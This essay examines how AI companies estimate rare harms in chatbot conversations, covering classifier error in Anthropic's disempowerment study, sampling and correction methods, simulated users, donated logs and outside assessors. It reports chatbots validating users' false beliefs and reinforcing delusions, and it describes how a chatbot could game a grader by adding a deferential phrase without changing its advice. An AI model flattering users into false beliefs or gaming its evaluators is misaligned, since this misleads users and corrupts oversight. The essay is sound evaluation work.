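One early reader of the study suspected that the false positive rate might exceed rates this low, since a person reading harmless conversations would probably misjudge more than one in 1,000. For false positives to reach the reported rate of severe reality distortion potential, Opus would have to wrongly give the top rating to about 1% of the 110,233 conversations that passed the screen, which the validation does not rule out.

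The evidence for the actualised cases is thinner. The researchers revised the prompts until Opus's answers matched their own judgements on "a handful of positive examples" from the rated conversations. They argue that even a few confirmed positives make a low false-positive rate reasonably certain, because a classifier prone to false positives would have wrongly flagged many conversations in the larger dataset.

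This argument makes a very bad classifier unlikely. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of conversations, it would raise 250 false alarms in every 5,000, and the researchers would surely have noticed. At a rate of 0.05%, there would be only two or three. Yet across the whole sample, that lower rate would produce about 750 false flags, slightly more than the 720 flags the study reports. The argument therefore can't establish whether the study's flags are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

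The confirmed examples are also weak evidence about precision. The researchers had adjusted the prompts to fit these examples, so agreement on them is not an independent test. Even if a handful means five, and all five had been randomly chosen flags that turned out to be correct, precision could still be as low as 48%.

However, false alarms would account for all 720 cases only if Opus was wrong about 10% of the conversations it judged, not 0.05%, because it made this judgement only about the roughly 7,200 conversations it had already rated moderate or severe. The prompt should help prevent such errors, because it requires explicit evidence and an answer of "Unknown" when in doubt. But Opus has to judge whether the user's new belief is false, often from the user's account alone. For example, a woman who thanks Claude for confirming that her husband is hiding money may be right.

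I doubt the true number is near zero. One summary describes about 50 cases in which users told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes", and some of them ended relationships or lost money. But the published confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% is far too narrow. If Opus wrongly answered yes for 1% of the 7,200, those errors would add 72 cases, more than the interval's margin of about 50.

Sharma and colleagues call their estimates of actualised disempowerment a likely lower bound, because many users never return to report what happened. The estimates are a lower bound only if missed cases outnumber false alarms, and they measured neither. The rate of severe disempowerment potential is similarly uncertain. If half of those ratings are wrong and the two models together catch 90% of true cases, the real rate is 0.04%. If a tenth are wrong and the models catch 40%, it is 0.17%. Sharma and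 colleagues rightly warn against reading their results as "high-precision estimates", but the decimal places they report encourage that reading.

### What counts as "potential"

The researchers explain the word "potential" by comparing Claude to a doctor. A doctor controls patients' access to medicines and shapes how they understand their own health, so every consultation has the potential to disempower the patient. Most patients still leave better off. By this definition, a correct rating of severe potential does not show that anyone was harmed.

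Anthropic's public summary blurs the distinction by defining severe potential as an AI role so extensive that the user's autonomous judgement is "fundamentally compromised". But the prompt for reality distortion allows a severe rating after a single reply if Claude confirms an extremely implausible belief and the stakes are very high. Such a reply is bad, but it doesn't show that the user's judgement is compromised. In the press, BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* dropped the word "potential" and reported signs of reality distortion in one chat in 1,300.

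Some of the flagged behaviour is an odd fit for the concepts being measured. In one group of conversations rated as having moderate action distortion potential, users had Claude write whole news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, to publish on social media. They gave detailed instructions on style and asked for text that would evade AI detectors. These users seem to have known exactly what they wanted, though readers may object to it. In a group rated moderately vulnerable, users wrote long role-plays about characters who were suicidal or abused. The summary mentions only two users who disclosed their own distress or used the role-play to work through trauma.

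Opus also failed to follow one of its written instructions. The authority scale measures whether users place Claude above themselves, and the prompt tells the model to answer "none" when users put themselves above Claude. But among the 539 conversations that the researchers analysed for this scale, users who made Claude the servant formed the second most common group. Sharma and colleagues report this as a sign of classifier error. It is also direct evidence that a detailed definition did not prevent a whole class of false positives. The researchers noticed the error only because the summaries happened to include who was calling whom "Master".

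### Trends and approval among rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends over time in the conversations that users had rated. They sampled 563,612 of these, about 43,000 a month from October 2024 to October 2025 and fewer from November. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply from around June 2025.

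The same models and prompts classified the conversations every month, so the rise can't be due to new classifiers or definitions, but it could be due to changes in the users. As Claude improved, fewer people may have had reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those that users rated. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their problems. The researchers raise both possibilities and show that the mix of topics doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within high-risk topics.

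*Who's in Charge?* notes that the rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the paper doesn't attribute it to any model. A change in Claude's style could have contributed even if its influence on users stayed the same. The reality distortion prompt lists words such as "definitely" and "absolutely" as possible signs of excessive confidence, so a chatbot that used them more often might be flagged more often. The paper's plain-language summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, states that disempowerment potential has increased over time but doesn't mention that the evidence comes only from conversations users chose to rate.

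In the same data, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general. This held for all three kinds of distortion. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings might therefore make the problem worse.

Part of that difference may come from timing. The approval rate for all conversations averaged about 77% in the first seven months and 83% afterwards, and flagged conversations were more common later. Suppose users in each period approved of flagged and unflagged conversations at the same rate, and three quarters of the flagged ones fell in the later period. Flagged conversations would then have an approval rate of 81.5%, against 79.8% overall. The paper mentions no control for month, but no month had an approval rate above 83.7%, so timing could explain at most about four points of the difference.

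The definitions may explain some of the rest. The prompts treat a lack of pushback from the user as a sign of greater severity, and people who don't argue with Claude are probably more likely to click thumbs-up. The definitions of actualised cases are tied even more closely to approval. A user thanking Claude for opening their eyes is one sign of actualised reality distortion, and these conversations had high approval. Actualised action distortion generally requires regret, and those conversations had low approval. Both results would be likely even if users had no general preference for being misled.

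### Claude models on both sides

Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 62% of the conversations in Anthropic's traffic that week, Haiku 4.5 handled 22% and Opus 4.5 handled 13%. Haiku also did the screening, and Opus did the rating. Sonnet helped draw the boundaries between severity levels. It generated examples for a researcher to classify until it judged the boundary clear. Correlated errors could therefore enter through the definitions, the screening or the ratings.

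Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing with users' existing beliefs and seldom by making things up. Fabrication may be rare, but this method would make it look rare even if it were not. Opus should be good at recognising agreement with a user's false beliefs, since a reply that answers a persecution theory with "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" is hard to miss. To recognise invented information, it needs the correct facts. The researchers prompted Opus to rely on its own judgement of expert consensus and not to research each claim exhaustively. If Sonnet gave a user a plausible but false account of how two drugs interact, and Opus would make the same mistake, Opus would rate the reply as accurate. Haiku might already have discarded the conversation as a routine factual question.

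In a separate experiment, the researchers had Opus grade Claude's replies to 360 invented conversations. Their review found that some grades differed for no apparent reason. In other cases, two replies gave identical advice but received different grades only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The researchers recommend including empowerment in the signals used to train chatbots. A chatbot trained with a grader like this one could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice, which would lower the measured rate.

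### Findings that hold up better

The differences between topics are more reliable than the overall rate. Opus rated about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential, compared with 5% of those about health or society and fewer than 1% of those about software. If false alarms were equally likely in every topic, they would account for less than one percentage point of each figure, because the software rate includes them and is still below 1%. At least seven of the eight points for relationships and lifestyle would then be correct detections.

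That assumption could fail, since ordinary relationship advice resembles the target behaviour much more than debugging does. But mistakes would explain the whole gap only if Opus wrongly flagged about one in 13 harmless relationship conversations. I think human reviewers would still rank relationships above software, even if they didn't confirm the 8% figure. Part of the gap also comes from the definitions, which exclude technical work, so a programmer who accepts every line of Claude's code without thinking counts as "none".

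Disempowerment potential was more common among users whom Opus rated as more vulnerable, dependent or attached. Treating this link as real requires a stronger assumption, that Opus's errors on one scale don't affect its ratings on the other. Opus rated both from the same transcript, and a user's evident distress may have led it to rate Claude's replies more severely, which would exaggerate the link.

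Outsiders can make these criticisms only because Sharma and colleagues published so much. Other developers can run the published prompts on their own traffic, and researchers can test them on public conversations that people are free to read. Anthropic has piloted a programme in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of Claude usage through Clio (now called Anthropic Insights). The institutions can ask questions Anthropic might not have asked, but their access does not by itself show whether the labels are right.

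## Ways to check a classifier without reading every conversation

There are two ways to check whether a classifier's labels are right. People can read some of the conversations it labelled, or they can test it on conversations whose correct labels they already know. Reading real conversations takes more labour and intrudes more on privacy, but it is the only way to measure how often the classifier errs on the conversations used to calculate a published rate.

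### Random samples on social platforms

For years, Meta and YouTube have estimated rare harms by randomly sampling what users viewed and having reviewers decide which items break the rules. The estimate is a share of views, so a violating item counts for more if it was viewed more. YouTube estimated that violating videos made up 0.16–0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020. The sample doesn't depend on the platform's detection software, so it includes violations that the software missed.

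A chatbot company could do the same with conversations by having people label a fresh random sample at each date. The company would learn how many mistakes the classifier makes and whether those mistakes change over time. Because the sample would include the chatbot's own failures, the company would also learn whether the classifier misses them. It would not learn whether the category matches the harm it is meant to measure, since the people labelling would apply the same definition as the classifier. The main drawback is privacy, because people would have to read users' conversations.

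### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest uses a language model for most of the reading. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for more than a year and estimates what share of each day's views went to content that breaks a given policy.

A plain random sample would contain few violations, so the system favours items that many people saw or that look risky. Each item gets a weight,

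weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε),

and the chance of drawing an item is proportional to its weight. The risk score comes from the software that enforces Pinterest's rules. The exponents ν and γ control how much the views and the score matter, and the small constant ε keeps low-scoring items in the draw. An LLM then labels the sampled items 1 (violation) or 0, and the system undoes the favouritism:

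estimated prevalence = sum of (views × label / p) ÷ sum of (views / p),

where p is the item's chance of being drawn. Of two items with equal views, one that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. The risk score therefore affects which items the LLM reads, but it does not push the estimate up or down.

For three policies, these samples contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can usually detect a week-to-week change of 5–6.5% in the rate. Labelling costs about 95% less than human review.

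Policy experts maintain a gold set, and the LLM and its prompt must pass a test on this set before a new measurement starts. After that, people check the labels on a random subsample of each day's items, and the team repeats the test on refreshed gold sets. On such sets, the LLM's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers'. To limit drift, the team keeps the same model version where it can and relabels old samples when a policy changes.

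The published confidence intervals cover sampling error but not labelling error. Dobi and colleagues mention the Rogan–Gladen formula as an option for correcting labelling error, but they prefer to keep the main metric simple and monitor the error rates separately. They acknowledge that labelling decisions and changes in content often move the daily figure more than sampling error does. Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so outsiders can copy the method but can't check the results.

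Chatbot companies could use the same weighting to fix a weakness in Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, where a small model filtered out conversations before a stronger model classified the rest. If the small model's output instead set each conversation's chance of being selected, the stronger model would also classify some conversations that the small model had rated harmless.

### How many conversations people would have to read

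At a prevalence of 0.07%, people would have to read about 143,000 random conversations to find 100 cases (100 / 0.0007). At two minutes each, that is about 2.4 years of full-time work for one person. The 95% confidence interval for the prevalence would then run from about 0.057% to 0.085%.

Reading flagged and unflagged conversations separately takes less work. Suppose the classifier flags 1,600 of a million conversations. One person could read them all in 53 hours. If 640 are true cases, precision is 40%, and there are at least 640 cases in the million.

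Any missed cases are among the other 998,400 conversations. Suppose people read 3,000 of these at random, which takes another 100 hours, and find no cases. When a random sample of n conversations contains no cases, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.1%, or about 1,000 missed cases. Sensitivity could be from 39% (640 of 1,640) to 100%, and prevalence from 0.064% to 0.164%. To show that sensitivity was at least 90%, people would have to read about 42,000 unflagged conversations and find no missed cases.

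Classifier scores can make this search more efficient, because missed cases tend to cluster just below the threshold. Suppose the classifier missed 160 cases, with 140 among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations (the near misses) and 20 among the remaining 988,400. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations would contain none of the 160 about 62% of the time. If people instead read 2,000 of the near misses and 1,000 of the rest, they would find about 28 missed cases among the near misses. Since they read one in five near misses, they would multiply by five and estimate 140 missed cases in that group. The company could then conclude that the classifier's sensitivity was probably not much above 82%.

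Sampling mostly high-scoring conversations gives a weaker guarantee about the rest. If reviewers read 1,000 low-scoring conversations and find no harm, that group could still contain almost 3,000 missed cases, and a single harmful conversation in the sample would add 988 to the estimate. If the classifier and the chatbot both fail to recognize the same kind of harm, the conversations containing it will probably have low scores. A company should therefore choose part of the sample by other means, such as users' complaints or the scores of an unrelated model.

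### Correcting the average with a small labelled sample

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines a classifier's labels on all the traffic with human labels on a small random sample. The sample shows how far the classifier's average is from the readers' average, and the company subtracts the difference:

estimated prevalence = share flagged in all traffic − average of (classifier label − human label) in the sample.

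Suppose a classifier flags 0.16% of a million conversations as harmful. People then label another 25,000 conversations from the same traffic and find 20 harmful ones. The classifier catches 16 of those, misses 4 and wrongly flags 24 harmless conversations, for a total of 40 flags. It therefore overcounts by 20 in 25,000, or 0.08 percentage points. Subtracting this from the original 0.16% gives a corrected estimate of 0.08%.

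The readers alone would also have estimated 0.08% (20 of 25,000), so what matters is whether the classifier makes the estimate more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the variance of each method, and with these numbers the formulas yield:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.08% | ±0.035 |
| Basic PPI | 0.08% | ±0.042 |
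| Tuned PPI | 0.08% | ±0.029 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.08% | ±0.052 |

Basic PPI is less precise here than using the human labels alone. Its uncertainty depends mainly on the number of classifier errors in the sample (28), while the uncertainty of the labels-only estimate depends on the number of true cases (20). For a rare harm, basic PPI helps only if the classifier makes fewer errors than there are true cases.

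The tuned version, called PPI++, gives the classifier only as much influence as it deserves:

estimated prevalence = share of cases in the sample + λ × (share flagged in all traffic − share flagged in the sample).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives basic PPI. For a rare harm and a sample much smaller than the traffic, the best λ is close to the classifier's precision, here about 0.4. The variance then falls by roughly precision times sensitivity, or 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. Reading 25,000 conversations would be as informative as reading about 36,000 without the classifier. If precision and sensitivity were both 90%, that figure would rise to about 120,000. PPI therefore saves the most labour for companies whose classifiers are already good.

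*Efficient Inference* proves that, in large samples, even basic PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the classifier is perfect. The paper also tested the methods on about 1,400 votes in which people chose the better of two chatbots' answers. With human labels for a tenth of the votes, tuned PPI gave 90% intervals that were 27–30 percentage points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76–96 points wide, which made them nearly useless.

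The paper's simulations covered prevalences from 10% to 90%, so they did not test rare harms. The formulas also become unreliable when the sample contains very few cases. At a prevalence of 0.08%, a sample of 1,000 conversations would most likely contain one case or none, which is too few for any correction to help much.

Rogan–Gladen's one remaining advantage over PPI is that a company can measure sensitivity on a gold set with hundreds of known cases. PPI needs a random sample of the traffic or one with known selection probabilities. But the gold set helps only if the classifier performs equally well on real conversations, and that assumption failed badly in earlier examples such as the self-harm detector trained on Reddit.

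None of these methods corrects the readers' own mistakes, so the conversations the readers mark still need a second reading. A large company can still afford the labour. A hundred people could read 25,000 conversations in a little over a day, and OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies.

### Conversations with known answers

Checks that don't use private chats need conversations from another source. Anthropic ran checks with and without private chats when it validated Clio, its tool for grouping Claude conversations.

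For the synthetic test, Tamkin and colleagues chose topics and had Claude write conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio then summarised and grouped the conversations, and the researchers compared its groups with the original topics. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 ordinary conversations to the correct topic out of 20, and accuracy ranged from about 93% to 95% across languages. On 19,488 conversations about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the difference to Claude's tendency to avoid writing and discussing such material, and part to overlapping topics.

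The test is cheap enough for a company to repeat whenever it changes the classifier. But every conversation in the worrying set was about something worrying, so the test can't measure how often Clio would wrongly flag a harmless one. Claude also wrote the conversations it then sorted. If it understood some kind of harm poorly, it might write poor examples of that harm and also fail to recognise real ones.

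The other test used private chats. People read 200 Claude conversations, half drawn at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety software, and rated how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with theirs. That is good evidence that Claude can put conversations in order of concern, but, as with the essay graders, a high correlation says little about counts. (Tamkin and colleagues note that a small number of Anthropic's employees may read conversations for limited purposes, which include auditing safety infrastructure. Checking a harm classifier would seem to qualify.)

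Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) has since warned researchers against relying too much on these results. The accuracy figures apply to topics. The original paper did not validate Clio's judgements of Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, so researchers should not cite the figures to support those judgements. The appendix also says that clusters "cannot be used to make strong claims about the prevalence of different harms". If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, and it can label ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". The appendix recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable" and using classifiers with fixed categories to estimate prevalence.

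Publicly known incidents provide real conversations at no cost to privacy. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and found 68 in which enough of the conversation was public. They made a harmless version of each by rewriting only the chatbot's replies. GPT-4o drafted the new replies, and people edited them. The researchers then tested ten moderation systems and three general-purpose LLMs, including these:

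| System | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o with written definitions | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written definitions | 60 | 3 |

Both versions in each pair contain the same messages from the user, so a classifier that reacts only to a sensitive topic will flag both, while one that detects a bad reply will flag only the original. The LLMs did much better than most of the specialised systems. The comparison slightly favours systems that judge one message at a time, because the researchers counted a flag on the user's message as a success in a harmful conversation but ignored users' messages in the corrected versions.

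The test is far too small to support a prevalence estimate. GPT-4o flagged 7.4% of the harmless conversations, and at that rate false alarms would far outnumber the true cases of any rare harm. The paper's "false positive rates" are false alarms divided by all flags rather than by all harmless conversations, so LLM Guard's rate is listed as 40% when it should be 51%.

RealHarm also defines harm from the company's point of view. Nearly 90% of the incidents mainly damaged a company's reputation, and misinformation was the most common problem. A classifier could do well on this set and still miss a chatbot encouraging someone to withdraw from friends, which rarely makes the news. Le Jeune and colleagues caution against using the dataset as a quantitative benchmark.

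### Testers and simulated users

Outsiders can test a live system without the company's permission by pretending to be users in crisis. The Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) describes a test of the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send to parents.

Such a test covers the whole chain from a teenager's message to a parent's phone, so it tests the safeguard well but gives ambiguous evidence about the classifier. If an alert doesn't arrive, only the company can tell whether the classifier missed the message, a later step dismissed the flag, or the notification got lost.

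Testers who stage conversations know which ones should trigger an alert, so they can estimate sensitivity, at least for the situations they act out. If a system caught all of 20 staged crises, we could be 95% confident that its sensitivity for crises of that kind was at least 86%. The testers could repeat the same scripts every month to look for drift. They can't realistically measure false alarms, because that would take tens of thousands of harmless conversations. Staged crises may also be too easy to recognise, as may the conversations clinicians write for tests.

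Simulated users make larger tests of this kind possible. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published an evaluation of how 77 variants of AI models respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The lab created 157 simulated users, ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and the models, and had automated judges score the replies for 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate those behaviours.

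The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models still struggled with less obvious cases, such as requests for creative writing that might be about the user's own suicide. Because the same simulated users talked to every model, a change in who uses chatbots can't explain the improvement. This makes simulation a much better way to measure change over time than comparing live rates from different years.

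Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult cases, so these percentages are not rates of harm among real users. They also depend on the automated judges. Transluce checked its judges and simulated users with several methods, including human labelling, and OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about real conversations that helped make the simulations more realistic. But Transluce used the human labels to test its own judges, so they don't provide error rates for the classifiers that companies use on their own traffic.

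Transluce has published the transcripts and more than a million judging results, so a company could run its own classifier on the transcripts, compare the labels with Transluce's, and have clinicians read the conversations where the labels differ and a random sample of the others. This would not involve any user's private chats. The company would learn whether its classifier recognises many kinds of harmful reply from many different chatbots, including the company's own, but not how often it wrongly flags ordinary conversations, such as those about homework or recipes.

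### Conversations that users donate

People who believe a chatbot harmed them can give researchers their chat logs and describe what happened afterwards, such as a hospital stay or a lost job, which transcripts rarely show. Donated logs can therefore help test whether a classifier's category corresponds to harm, which random samples and simulations can't do.

In a 2026 study of delusional conversations, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford compared a sample of an LLM's labels with human ones. The LLM had assigned 391,562 messages to 28 categories, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient. The messages came from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The study directly checked an LLM classifier on real conversations that went badly, although the classifier was the researchers' own.

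Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, came closer to testing a company's tools. OpenAI had published classifiers with its study of emotional use, and in October 2025 Adler applied them to the ChatGPT logs of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had come to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a great mathematical discovery. In a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% for unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% for praising his uniqueness.

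Classifiers based on OpenAI's published definitions could thus have drawn attention to a conversation that was going badly wrong. But one donated log can't show how often they flag harmless conversations. If they also flagged half of all ordinary cooking chats for unwavering agreement, a flag would be much less useful as a warning. The test also doesn't show whether OpenAI ran these classifiers on Brooks's conversation at the time.

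Donated logs can't be used to estimate how common harm is, because donors choose to take part. People who died, who never realised that their beliefs were false or who are ashamed of what they wrote will be missing. The friends and relatives donors wrote about also haven't consented to the use of the logs. Still, companies now lack a set of conversations with known consequences to check their classifiers against, and a few hundred donated logs would give them one.

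### Outside researchers and assessors

A company can also let outsiders study its private data. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot programme, the nonprofit METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only counts and descriptions of clusters. These let METR compare usage before and after a model release, but they did not show whether Claude had answered correctly about any given conversation.

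In the pilot, each group tried its questions on the public WildChat conversations before using private data. People could label some of those conversations at the same stage to check the classifier. Anthropic's staff also reviewed every cluster description and removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions, because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading descriptions. Reading the descriptions can expose a gross error, but it is unlikely to reveal that a classifier missed one case in three.

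In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would get deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives METR "employee-like access" and names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. Anthropic says the arrangement is meant to narrow the gap between what a company knows about its systems and what outsiders know. METR's first report under high access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI speeds up AI research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

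OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Their access is narrower than "employee level", the phrase OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

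In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its part is to spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its staff can read transcripts from training and evaluation runs and ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

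None of these announced projects aims to compare a harm classifier's labels with human readings of users' conversations. "Monitoring systems" could include such a comparison, and an assessor with this much access could carry it out without publishing any user's words. The assessor would need a random sample of conversations, the classifier's hidden labels and a few trained readers, and could then publish only the counts of correct flags, false alarms, missed cases and correctly ignored conversations.

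### Legal duties to count

Under California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and use evidence-based methods to measure such thoughts. The law doesn't require them to validate their measurements or to publish a sensitivity, a false-positive rate or the results of any human review of conversations.

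The number of referrals depends on the detector as well as on the users. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 users in crisis in a year and make one referral for each person they flag. One detects 9,000 of them and raises 3,000 false alarms, so its operator reports 12,000 referrals. The other detects 4,000 and raises 500 false alarms, so its operator reports 4,500. The second chatbot has just as many users in crisis but misses most of them, so a reader comparing the two totals could wrongly conclude that it has fewer.

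The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that moderate users' content automatically to publish indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error. This rule covers decisions about users' posts, not chatbots' effects on their users, but it shows that lawmakers can require error rates as well as totals. A similar clause in a chatbot law would have to require companies to measure error on a random sample of conversations labelled by humans. Otherwise, companies could comply by reporting a score from an easy test.

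### What a published rate should disclose

A company that publishes a rate of harm should give readers enough information to judge it:

| What to disclose | What readers could not otherwise tell |
|---|---|
| The unit, the period and the number of items measured | Whether the rate describes messages, conversations or people |
| The share flagged before any correction | How much the correction changed the result |
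| The definition, the classifier's version and the dates of any changes | Whether a rise or fall came from a new measuring tool |
| Counts of correct flags, false alarms, missed cases and correctly ignored items in a human-labelled random sample | How accurate the classifier is on this traffic |
| Who labelled the sample, whether they saw the classifier's labels and how often they agreed | How far to trust the human labels |
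| Whether the company trained the chatbot on the classifier's scores or definitions | Whether the two are likely to share blind spots |
| Any evidence of what later happened to flagged and unflagged users | Whether the category corresponds to harm |

Companies may reasonably withhold some details. For example, a full prompt could help people evade a classifier for planned violence, and raw totals could reveal commercial information. Error counts from a sample of 25,000 conversations raise neither concern.

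The main disclosure for the worked example would take only a few sentences. The classifier flagged 0.16% of a million random conversations from one week. Clinicians who could not see its labels read another 25,000 from the same week and found 20 cases. The classifier had caught 16 of them, which puts its sensitivity between 56% and 94%. It had also wrongly flagged 24 other conversations. The corrected rate is 0.08%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.11%.
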